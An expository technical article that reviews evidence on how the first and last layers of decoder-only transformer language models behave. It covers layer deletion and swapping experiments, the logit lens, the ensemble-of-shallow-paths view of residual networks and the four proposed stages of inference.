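# What the First and Last Layers Do in Decoder-Only Transformer Language Models

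## The residual stream and the two claims about first and last layers

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current ones are decoder-only transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers in order. The layers have the same internal design but different learned weights. The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers.

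This design does not assign different tasks to different layers, so any division of labour comes from training. Experiments show that the first and last layers differ from the middle ones, and researchers have made two claims about them. The first is that the last layers apply nearly the same transformation to every input. The second is that the early layers act like an ensemble of many short, parallel computations rather than one long chain in which each step depends on the one before. Both claims matter to engineers who delete layers to make models cheaper, and to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its intermediate states.

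### From tokens to a next-token distribution

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2, and each position in the text keeps one vector of that length through every layer. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and anything that one layer passes to another travels through it.

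Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions in the text into the current one; in a decoder-only model it has no access to later positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. In the pre-norm design, which Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, set out for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, each part receives a rescaled copy of the stream, while the stream itself stays as it is. Count the layers from 1 to $L$ and write $h_l$ for the residual stream after layer $l$. Then:

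$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1} + a_l))$$
$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

The stack starts from the embedding, $h_0$. Layer $l$ then adds its update, $u_l = a_l + m_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that Pythia, a family of research models, uses a variant in which attention and the MLP run in parallel. Its MLP therefore receives $h_{l-1}$ without $a_l$.

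After the last layer the model normalises once more, multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

The vector $z$ holds one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and $p$ is the probability distribution over the next token. When the model predicts the token after a prompt, this step uses only the stream at the prompt's last position. By then, attention has given that position access to every earlier token (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026).

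Adding up all the layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_L$$

The layers do not work independently, even though this makes it look as if they do. Layer 10 computes its update from a stream that already contains the updates of layers 1 to 9, so removing layer 3 can change $u_{10}$. The equations don't determine whether that change is large or negligible, and much of the dispute over the early layers is about which it is in trained models.

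The equations do give early layers one advantage over late ones. Every part receives a normalised input, so at the start of training its output has the same expected size at every depth, while the stream grows as updates are added. Csordás and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for a late layer to change the stream's direction. Training could compensate with larger weights in late layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, counteracts this.

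The design has lasted, and Sebastian Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, finds DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* includes some exceptions. Tencent's Hy4 has four residual streams instead of one. A 26.4-billion-parameter model from November 2026 runs its first six and last six layers once and the twelve between them three times, for 48 layer applications from 24 distinct layers. Its designers therefore chose to treat the two ends differently from the middle. Nearly all the evidence on the two claims comes from the ordinary design, with one stream and no repeated layers.

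### Deleting, swapping and reading out layers

Zero ablation deletes a layer by setting its update to zero, so that $h_l = h_{l-1}$. *TELL-TALE* (2025), a paper on pruning, describes this as making the layer the identity map. Later layers still run, but on a stream unlike those they received in training. A large loss of accuracy can therefore mean that the missing update carried needed information, or only that later layers work poorly on unfamiliar input. A layer swap runs layer $l+1$ before layer $l$. Both layers still add their updates to the stream, but each computes its update from a different input than usual.

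To express how far such an intervention moves a model's predictions, researchers often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original next-token distribution $p$ and the new one $q$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the distributions are equal, and large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a distance. For two tokens with $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.9, 0.1)$, it is 0.51, but swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.37. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) notes that for a fixed $p$ it differs only by a constant from cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

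The logit lens leaves the computation alone and takes a reading partway through. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. One takes the stream after layer $l$ and treats it as if it were the last:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

The result may not make sense. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotation later without changing its output, and the lens would show noise. The post gives two reasons why trained transformers tend not to do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates is easiest, and weight decay favours many small changes over one big one. In GPT-2, the readouts go from nonsense or crude guesses in the early layers to something near the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Still, *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that readouts from early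 layers in particular can be poorly calibrated, because training optimises only the final readout. Two later tools, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, apply a fixed correction for the skipped layers before the unembedding.

### The claim about the last layers

Part of this claim is true by construction. The unembedding $W_U$ is the same matrix for every input. Most recent models use RMSNorm as the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its root mean square and multiplies it by fixed weights. In these models, the logits are therefore a fixed linear function of $h_L$, apart from one scale factor per position. The scale factor can make a prediction more or less confident, but it cannot change the ranking of the tokens. The open question is about the last $k$ layers, which take $h_{L-k}$ to $h_L$, for some small $k$.

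"Nearly the same transformation" can mean at least three things for those layers, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

- (a) The fixed-map version: within one model, a single linear map approximates the last layers on all inputs.
- (b) The any-depth version: the last layers perform the same function whether the model is shallow or deep.
- (c) The any-family version: the last layers perform the same function in GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and other model families, despite differences in architecture and training.

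Written out, the fixed-map version holds that

$$h_L \approx A_k\,h_{L-k} + b_k$$

where the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ depend on the model and on $k$ but never on the text. (Strictly, the offset $b_k$ makes this an affine map.) The logit lens is the special case in which $A_k$ changes nothing and $b_k$ is zero. One should not expect an exact fit, because attention in the last $k$ layers can still bring in information from other positions. Nor does a small error in the vector settle the matter. When updates are small next to the stream, a map that leaves the stream unchanged already scores well, so a fair test also has to compare the next-token distributions.

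A strong form of the fixed-map version appears in *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a paper on appending random vectors to a model's prompt. It describes late-layer states as roughly linearly related to the logits, and concludes that the late layers function as "a progressive linear readout rather than as representation-transforming blocks". The paper makes this remark in an appendix, to justify leaving the last two layers out of some attention heatmaps. It cites the 2023 work on the tuned lens as support and does not test the claim. The conclusion also doesn't follow from near-linearity, because a linear map can rotate a vector, erase some of its components and amplify others, so a nearly linear layer can still transform the representation thoroughly. In Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the stream before and after each layer, and found that the last layer turns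 it by close to a right angle, far more than most middle layers do. If a fixed map can approximate that layer, the map must also change the stream substantially.

The same measurements are one source for the any-depth version. Across Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers turn the stream by similarly large angles, whereas the average angle in the middle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers "may implement depth-independent functions". Their caution is warranted because an angle measures the size of a change, not its content. "The last layers" is also ambiguous, since the last two layers of a 24-layer model could correspond to either the last two or the last four layers of a 48-layer model. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallower Qwen model to each layer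 of a deeper one, and the best matches lay at equal relative depth. This favours the last four, which would mean that a deeper model uses more layers for the same final work.

The main source for the any-family version is Lad and colleagues, who propose four "universal" stages of inference based on models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. "The same function" has a looser meaning here, because models with different vocabularies and vector lengths cannot share a matrix. We can compare only the effects of their layers, such as whether the last layers make the prediction more confident. If the last layers had the same effect in every family but produced it by strongly nonlinear means, the any-family version would hold and the fixed-map version would fail. Other papers use a common division into early, middle and late roles to explain their results. *Do Hidden States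 Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that, in five different models, the best place to extract a signal of whether an answer is correct is at about 65–70% of the depth. It attributes this to late layers compressing representations toward the output distribution. This agreement is weak evidence about the final few layers, since it was found only about two-thirds of the way through the models.

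### The claim about the early layers

The second claim comes from work on image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied networks in which each layer adds to its input, as in a transformer. A signal can go through or around each layer, so $L$ layers give $2^L$ paths. They found that these paths "do not strongly depend on each other". Bau Lab's *Transformer Stages*, a summary of the work of Lad and colleagues, applies the idea to language models and describes their residual connections as forming "ensembles of relatively shallow computational paths".

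Neither of them confines this to the early layers. The claim about early layers is more specific, and three results would count in its favour. Deleting an early layer should cost little, and deleting several should raise the error gradually. Swapping early layers should cost little as well. And early layers should not need one another's results, which one can check directly: skip one layer, let the rest run, and see whether the updates of the layers after it change. Csordás and colleagues use the ratio

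$$\frac{\|u_l - \bar{u}_l\|}{\|u_l\|}$$

where $\bar{u}_l$ is the update of layer $l$ after the skip. A value near 0 means that layer $l$ did not depend on the missing one; at 1, the change is as large as the update itself.

The members of an ensemble must contribute to its result, so showing that a layer can be deleted with little damage is not enough to show that a network acts as an ensemble. A layer that does nothing can also be deleted or swapped with little damage. Liu and colleagues describe a stricter condition, ensemble averaging, in which many layers push toward the same result, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel. Even then, "ensemble" is an analogy, because an ordinary ensemble averages the outputs of separate networks, while the paths in a residual network share layers and train together. Veit and colleagues also say that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

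Similarity between the states at successive layers is poor evidence either way. Suppose every layer added an update of the same size, at right angles to all the others, so that no layer duplicated another. Ignoring the embedding, the streams after layers 31 and 32 would still have a cosine similarity of 0.98, because they share 31 updates. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculate what such updates would give on a measure that runs from 1, when the states at all layers are alike, to $L$, when they are unrelated. The result is $2L/(L+1)$, which stays below 2 however deep the model is. Fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured fall another 20–44% below that value. They attribute most of the shortfall to correlation between updates, and warn against reading it as a sign that layers go unused.

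Researchers disagree about where in the stack ensemble-like behaviour lies, but most evidence from language models suggests that it isn't at the start. Lad and colleagues could delete or swap middle layers with little harm to predictions, but doing either to the first layer ruined the predictions of every model they tried. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025) reports a similar tolerance in Llama2-7B, except in the first and last few layers. In a write-up of pruning experiments, the AI company Zyphra reports that the most removable layers are deeper in the network, but says the final layer should never be dropped. Csordás and colleagues, who studied dependence between layers, come close to reversing the claim. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found signs that the first half of the stack builds on its own results, while layers in the second half matter for the output but depend little on one another.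 Liu and colleagues place the averaging in the middle layers and treat the first and last layers separately.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of test, since a layer may be redundant for one purpose and necessary for another. Csordás and colleagues cite an earlier pruning study in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but a larger effect on mathematics. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes that language-model studies often find the redundancy in middle-to-late layers. It also cites 2026 work by Kim and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, in which the pattern of redundancy changed substantially with the calibration objective, the criterion for choosing which layers to remove.

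## Counting paths through a residual network

The ensemble idea starts from the $2^L$ paths a signal can take by going through or around each of $L$ layers. The length of a path is the number of layers it goes through. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ paths of length $k$, so the lengths follow a binomial distribution and most lie near $L/2$. A 32-layer model has about 4.3 billion paths, and only one goes through all 32 layers.

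With three layers there are eight paths:

| Length | Paths, by the layers they go through | Left after deleting layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | (none) |
| 1 | 1; 2; 3 | 1; 3 |
| 2 | 1–2; 1–3; 2–3 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1–2–3 | no path |

Deleting any one layer removes half of the paths, here four of the eight. It removes a larger share of the longer paths, taking one of the three paths of length 1, two of the three of length 2, and the only path of length 3.

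### When the paths add up to the output

So far this is only a fact about a diagram. It describes the computation only if the output is a sum with one term for each path, which is true when every layer is linear. Let $x$ be the stream that enters the first layer, at all positions together (attention mixes positions), and let three layers multiply their input by the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, in that order. Each layer adds its result to the stream, so

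$$h_3 = (I+C)(I+B)(I+A)\,x = (I + A + B + C + BA + CA + CB + CBA)\,x$$

The eight terms are the eight paths. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expansion for any number of linear layers.

Real layers are not linear. Write $f_l$ for the function that turns the stream into layer $l$'s update. After two layers,

$$h_2 = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$$

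This is exact, but it has three terms for four paths. Getting a fourth term would require splitting the last one into $f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x))$, which is not equal to it when $f_2$ is nonlinear. Normalisation alone breaks the equality. Suppose layer 2 normalises its input and then applies a matrix, and layer 1's update happens to equal $x$. Layer 2 then receives $2x$, which normalises to the same vector as $x$, so its update is $f_2(x)$, while the split version gives $2f_2(x)$.

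This mistake is easy to make. *The residual expansion*, a LessWrong post, expressed a whole transformer as a sum of nonlinear paths, and its writer withdrew the formula after another user, Joseph Miller, pointed out the error. In his reply, Miller distinguished drawing every route through the network separately, as Veit and colleagues did in what they call the unraveled view, from claiming that the output is the sum of the routes. The word "path" tends to blur these two ideas, but one can draw the routes without making that claim.

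Chen and colleagues recover a sum by approximating each layer with a generalised Taylor series. This gives $2^L$ path terms plus a remainder that need not vanish however many terms of the series one keeps. They also note that gradients can still be expanded this way. By the chain rule, the effect of a tiny change in $x$ on the output is the product of factors $(I + J_l)$, where $J_l$ holds the first-order effects of layer $l$'s input on its update. This product expands into $2^L$ terms with no remainder. But each $J_l$ depends on the stream that layer $l$ received, so deleting an earlier layer also changes the later factors.

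### Why a swap should cost less than a deletion

The linear case also gives a prediction about experiments. Take two adjacent layers, $A$ and then $B$:

$$(I+B)(I+A) = I + A + B + BA$$

Deleting $A$ leaves $I + B$, which removes $A + BA$. Swapping the layers gives $I + A + B + AB$, which keeps the single-layer terms and differs from the original only by $BA - AB$. If each layer's update is at most a tenth as long as its input, the deletion can change the result by up to 11% of the length of $x$, and the swap by at most 2%.

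For nonlinear layers the argument holds approximately, provided that the updates are small and the layers smooth. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply every update by a factor $\lambda$ and prove that

$$h_L = x + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} f_j'(x)\,f_i(x) + O(\lambda^3)$$

where $f_j'(x)$ is the matrix of first-order effects of $x$ on $f_j$. The first sum is the same whatever order the layers run in. Order matters only from the $\lambda^2$ term on, whereas deleting a layer already removes a term of size $\lambda$.

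A swap that does little damage is weaker evidence that two layers are independent than it may seem. If $A$ and $B$ are the same matrix, swapping them changes nothing, yet $B$ still acts on $A$'s result, and $BA$ can be large. A swap can also do damage when layer $B$ does not depend on $A$ at all ($BA = 0$), because $A$ now receives $B$'s update, which it never did in training.

Small updates also don't guarantee that short paths dominate a deep model. With 32 layers and updates a tenth as long as their inputs, the 32 paths of length 1 can add up to 3.2 times the length of $x$. Each of the 496 paths of length 2 is ten times smaller, but together they can reach 4.96 times the length of $x$. Dherin and Munn set $\lambda$ to $1/L$ to keep each order of the expansion from growing with depth, and could then train networks with thousands of layers without normalisation. However, test accuracy was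 better with $\lambda$ near $1/\sqrt{L}$. For 32 layers that is 0.18 rather than 0.03, which gives longer paths much more weight.

### The experiments on image networks

Veit and colleagues tested the path view on networks that classify small photographs into ten categories. Their main network has 110 layers by the usual count for image models, grouped into 54 modules. Each module corresponds to a transformer layer. For comparison, they trained VGG, an older design in which each layer replaces its input rather than adding to it, which leaves only one path.

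Deleting any layer of the 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single module from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few modules that reduce the image's resolution, where accuracy fell modestly. A 200-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection gave similar results.

They then deleted modules at random in growing numbers, and the error rose smoothly. With 10 of the 54 gone it was around 20%, against about 6% for an intact network of this kind. Only one path in 1,024 survives such a deletion. (The paper puts it at about one in a million, which is a slip: $2^{44}$ of $2^{54}$ paths remain.) The survivors are mostly short, since the share of paths of length $k$ left after deleting $d$ of $n$ modules is

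$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With $d = 10$ of the $n = 54$ modules deleted, 34% of paths survive at length 5, 8% at length 11 and 0.04% at length 27, the most common length. Deleting 20 modules severely reduced performance.

Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, and again the error rose smoothly with the amount of disorder. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, point out a limit of this test. Image networks of this type consist of a few stages with different resolutions, and only modules within the same stage can be swapped, so no module moved from one stage to another. The two tests also don't show whether swapping modules does less damage than deleting them, because Veit and colleagues plotted the deletion error against the number of modules removed and the reordering error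 against a rank correlation between the old and new orders. In language models, researchers have applied both interventions to the same layers, which allows a more direct comparison.

The word "shallow" in the paper's title is based on a measurement of gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights in training. Veit and colleagues ran the network forward as usual, then picked $k$ modules at random for the backward pass. They sent the gradient through those modules without using their skip connections, bypassed all the others, and measured how much of the gradient reached the input. This amount shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. Multiplying it by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 modules (10 to 34 layers), which make up 0.45% of all paths. They also trained a network with a random 23 of its 54 modules active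 in each batch, so that most of its paths were about this length. It did as well as the full network (5.96% error against 6.10%).

This is good evidence that training doesn't need the long paths, but weaker evidence about what the trained network computes, because a path may carry little gradient and still matter to the output. Multiplying path counts by gradient sizes also ignores direction, and gradients from different paths can reinforce or cancel one another.

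Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, directly tested whether the outputs of the subnetworks add up. They ran every subset of modules in two ImageNet networks. The 8-module network has 256 subsets, which they ran on 10,000 images, and the 16-module network has 65,536, which they ran on 1,000 images. If each subset's output were the contribution of an independent path, the average over all subsets should resemble the full network's output. The average's top category matched the full network's for 0.6% of images in the smaller network and 2.5% in the larger.

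An exact decomposition does exist, but its terms are interactions. The interaction of a set $S$ of modules is what they produce together beyond what all smaller sets within $S$ already explain:

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the output with only the modules in $T$ switched on. Yan and colleagues squared these terms and added them up by the size of $S$. The total peaked at sets of 5 modules in the smaller network and 10 in the larger. In the smaller one, sets of up to three modules held only about 14%. Shrinking all the updates moved the weight toward small sets, as the theory predicts, but it also changed the answers. At half scale, the smaller network agreed with its original prediction on 5% of images.

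These results rule out a simple sum of short paths in those two networks. They are weaker evidence that five or ten modules cooperate in an organised way. An interaction of size $k$ combines $2^k$ outputs with alternating signs, so unstructured variation contributes more to larger interactions. If the outputs of the subsets were independent random numbers, the average interaction size, weighted in the same way, would be two thirds of the number of modules, or 5.3 and 10.7. Yan and colleagues measured 5.0 and 9.9. Most of the subsets also leave out many modules, and the networks never ran that way during training.

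### Paths through attention heads

Elhage and colleagues carried path expansion over to transformers in 2021, with simplifications that make it exact. Their models have attention but no MLPs, and they leave normalisation out of the equations. In addition, they hold the attention patterns fixed. Each attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and a head's pattern $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Once these numbers are fixed, a head is linear: it takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions and multiplies it by a matrix $W_{OV}$. For a one-layer model, the logits at position $i$ are then

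$$z_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_{\text{heads } h} \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $t_j$ marks which token is at position $j$ and $W_E$ is the embedding matrix. The first term is the path around the layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can learn little more than which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head. A second layer adds paths through two heads in succession, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual attention heads.

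"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" measures how much paths of each length matter by running the model several times. The first run records all attention patterns, and every later run reuses them. The second run saves the heads' outputs but doesn't add them to the residual stream, so only the path that skips every layer remains. The third run adds those saved outputs to the stream in place of the newly computed ones, which brings in the paths through one head. Each further run uses the outputs saved in the run before it and brings in paths through one more head. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the added paths contribute. In a two-layer model, the paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly.

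The same model depends on a two-step computation, although it looks like an ensemble of shallow paths. Some second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. They can do this only because a first-layer head has already added information about the preceding token to each position. The second layer uses this information to compute its attention pattern, which the analysis takes as given. Short paths can therefore account for nearly all of the output even when one layer relies on another. Researchers still use the method on small models. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applies it to a transformer with two attention blocks and an MLP between them, treating the MLP's output as a single term instead of splitting it into paths.

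Treating each head, rather than each layer, as a separate branch makes the average path longer. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, count $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths of length $l$ in a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer. In a six-layer model, the average path goes through four layers with two heads per layer and about 5.5 with twelve, compared with three when counting by layer. Most paths are long by this count, so the argument that the network is effectively shallow has to rest on what the paths contribute.

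Dong and colleagues give a reason long paths might contribute little. A head replaces each position's vector with an average over positions, and repeated averaging makes the positions alike. A path through many heads is a network of attention layers with no MLPs or skip connections. They prove that in such a network, all positions converge to the same vector extremely fast as depth grows, under a condition on the size of the weights.

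Dong and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained for three tasks: memorising random labels, sorting eight letters, and finding which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. They then measured each trained model's accuracy using only a random sample of paths of one length. Paths of length 1 reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. None of these tasks is language modelling, and a long path that is useless alone could still correct errors when added to the others. Paths again depend on layers they skip, since a path that goes only through layer 5 uses an attention pattern that layers 1 to 4 helped to determine. Dong and colleagues also describe the members of the ensemble as interdependent.

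Hussain, Zaki and Subramanian (2023), in *The Information Pathways Hypothesis*, also call transformers ensembles, but their pathways are chains of attention links between tokens. Each sub-model keeps all its layers and loses only some of those links. They took a 16-layer decoder trained normally on Wikipedia articles, let it use a random quarter of its attention links at a time, mostly between nearby tokens, and averaged the predictions of 50 such runs. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 17.98 to 17.46. On a second dataset, which the model predicts byte by byte, averaging made the result slightly worse. This is an ensemble in the ordinary sense, because it averages separate outputs, but it concerns redundancy between tokens and offers no evidence that a model is shallow or that its early layers are independent.

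### Other explanations for the same robustness

An ensemble should lose accuracy gradually as its members are removed, whatever the order. Veit and colleagues relied mainly on the gradual rise in error as evidence, but at least two other accounts also predict it.

Greff and colleagues propose that the modules of a stage all estimate the same features. The first makes a rough estimate and the rest refine it. Deleting or reordering the refining modules does limited harm because each still receives an estimate of the same features. They object that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a module can cope with input from a different subnetwork. Their account also explains why the modules that change the resolution are exceptions, since these start a new set of features. In three of the four stages of a 50-layer network, they found that the difference between a module's estimates and the stage's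 final values averaged about zero, with a spread that narrowed from module to module. A transformer's stream has the same size throughout, so the account doesn't predict where a new stage would begin.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derive a similar picture from the training loss $\mathcal{L}$. For small updates,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_l u_l \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l-1}}$$

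Training therefore favours updates that point down the gradient of the loss, so each module takes a small step toward a better answer. In four types of image network, the updates did point that way on average, most clearly in the later modules. Removing one module does little harm to the network's performance because it removes only one small step of many.

In two of the four types of residual network, the first module's update was up to twice as long as its input, and deleting the first few modules was catastrophic, while most later ones could be deleted with minimal effect. One of these two types keeps its stream the same size throughout, as a transformer does. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early modules tend to build new representations and later ones tend to refine them. At the start of the stack, this is close to the opposite of how an ensemble behaves.

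Skipping a layer and measuring how later layers' updates change can help to show whether the layers act as an ensemble or refine a shared estimate. The later updates would stay the same in an ensemble, but should change if the layers refine a shared estimate, because skipping one leaves a larger error to correct. The test is harder to interpret when the skipped layer's update is small, since removing it barely affects later layers in either case.

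## Deleting and reordering layers in trained models

### One layer at a time

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion test of Veit and colleagues on a language model, in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it on a transformer before. They deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on text from the Pile, which EleutherAI used to train the model. Only the first layer was crucial, and they describe the damage from deleting any other layer, including the last, as nearly imperceptible. However, the scale of their chart is large enough to show the much higher loss without the first layer, so a moderate increase from deleting another layer would be hard to see.

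Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers, using one million tokens from the Pile. The 2025 version of their paper covers 16 models: four GPT-2, four Pythia, three from Microsoft's Phi family, three Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.2. For the GPT-2 and Pythia models, they report the KL divergence from the original predictions, how often the most likely token stays the same, and the change in entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Each deletion has a matching swap. For example, the swap that runs the layers in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 matches the deletion that runs 1, 2, 4, 5, so the two differ only in whether layer 3 runs late or not at all.

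Lad and colleagues found that models with a deleted or swapped layer kept their original top prediction 72–95% of the time. They don't say which layers this range covers, but it presumably describes those between the first and last, since deleting or swapping the first layer ruins the output. The model then spreads its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers has the same effect in Pythia models, but GPT-2 models largely keep their predictions.

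Lad and colleagues also write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model. This claim is broader than their GPT-2 result, and it conflicts with what Belrose and colleagues found when they deleted the last layer of Pythia 6.9B. Part of the conflict may come from treating deletions and swaps alike. Deleting layer 32 means the unembedding is applied to the output of layer 31, much as in the logit lens. In a swap, layer 31 operates on a residual stream that layer 32 has already changed. Swaps do little damage when updates are small, but the last layer of Pythia-410M rotates the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees. The two studies also measure damage differently, and a deletion can change a model's predictions without making them much worse at matching real text.

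Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them in every model, as the path expansion predicts for small updates. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some layers' operations commute, meaning their order doesn't matter, but call for further experiments.

They also examined what the swapped layers add to the residual stream in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the second half of both models, a swapped MLP produced much the same output as it had in its original position. That output was nearly perpendicular to the outputs of its neighbours and of the MLP it had replaced. These MLPs therefore depend little on their exact position, but they do not duplicate one another. Members of an ensemble that averages many estimates of the same thing would probably overlap somewhat, although a small shared component could go unnoticed in vectors this long. The attention outputs became more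 alike in the second half of GPT-2 XL but more nearly perpendicular in Pythia.

### Four proposed stages of inference

From these experiments and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages that they expect to find in every model.

| Stage | Position | Proposed function | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine the pieces of words and names, using nearby tokens | Deleting or swapping a layer ruins the output |
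| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features of meaning and context step by step | Logit-lens readouts barely approach the final prediction, while probing and patching find more and more relevant information; attention contributes heavily |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into plausible next tokens, using many components together | MLPs matter more, neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and readouts start moving quickly toward the final prediction |
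| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the model's confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Probing means training a small classifier to detect some property from the stream, such as the place a text mentions. Patching means copying an internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes with it. Lad and colleagues add that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide different patterns for particular kinds of token.

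The deletion and swap results support only part of this scheme. They distinguish the first layer and, in some models, the last from the rest, but they do not separate feature engineering from prediction ensembling, because layers on both sides of the midpoint tolerate deletion. Lad and colleagues infer ensembling partly from this robustness, but they describe the layers before the midpoint, which are also robust, as building features step by step. The evidence for a boundary between the two stages comes from the readouts and the neurons. Disrupting the first layer ruins predictions, which shows that later layers need whatever it adds, but not that it combines pieces of words.

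The scheme also places the ensemble in the second half of the model, so it is a poor source for the claim that early layers form an ensemble.

### Rearranging the middle layers

A model could still work after any single swap and yet depend on the overall order of its layers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* tests this by altering a whole block of middle layers at once, mainly in Llama2-7B, without retraining. The experiments widen the block step by step and run the layers before and after it as usual. They score the altered models on science questions (ARC), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), word prediction (LAMBADA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table lists the alterations from least to most harmful, by median score.

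| Treatment of the middle block | What each layer in the block receives |
|---|---|
| Run in parallel, average the outputs, repeat three times | The same input as the others, then the average of all outputs |
| Run in random order | The output of some other layer in the block |
| Run in reverse order | The output of the layer that normally follows it |
| Run in parallel once, average the outputs | The same input as the others |
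| Skip the block | Nothing |
| Replace every layer with a copy of the central one | The output of the copy before it |

Running layers in the wrong order therefore works better than removing them. Running the block's layers in parallel is the closest to a direct test of whether they act as an ensemble, because no layer in the block can use another's output. In this test, scores declined gradually on every task except GSM8K.

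The way the researchers combined the outputs complicates this test. If $h$ is the stream that enters a block of $M$ layers, and each layer's output includes the stream it received, averaging gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(h + f_i(h)\bigr) = h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)$$

The path expansion has the same sum of single-layer terms, but without the factor $1/M$. With ten layers in parallel, that factor reduces each update to a tenth of its usual size. If this shrinkage were the main problem, repeating the parallel block should help, and the best number of repetitions should grow in proportion to $M$. The researchers found both, except when they put nearly all the layers in parallel. Their explanation is that some layers contribute only after others have supplied suitable input. Repetition also allows this, since each layer receives the others' results from the second round on.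 The results therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations. Adding up the updates at full size in a single round would help distinguish them.

Because the copies failed, the researchers conclude that middle layers perform different functions. But the failure doesn't rule out an ensemble either, because copying one member also makes an ensemble's errors larger. Independent errors of equal size from $M$ members add up to about $\sqrt{M}$ times one error, whereas the errors of $M$ copies don't cancel and add up to $M$ times one error. In further measurements of the copied version, the states drifted apart from layer to layer, toward values that the later layers had not received in training.

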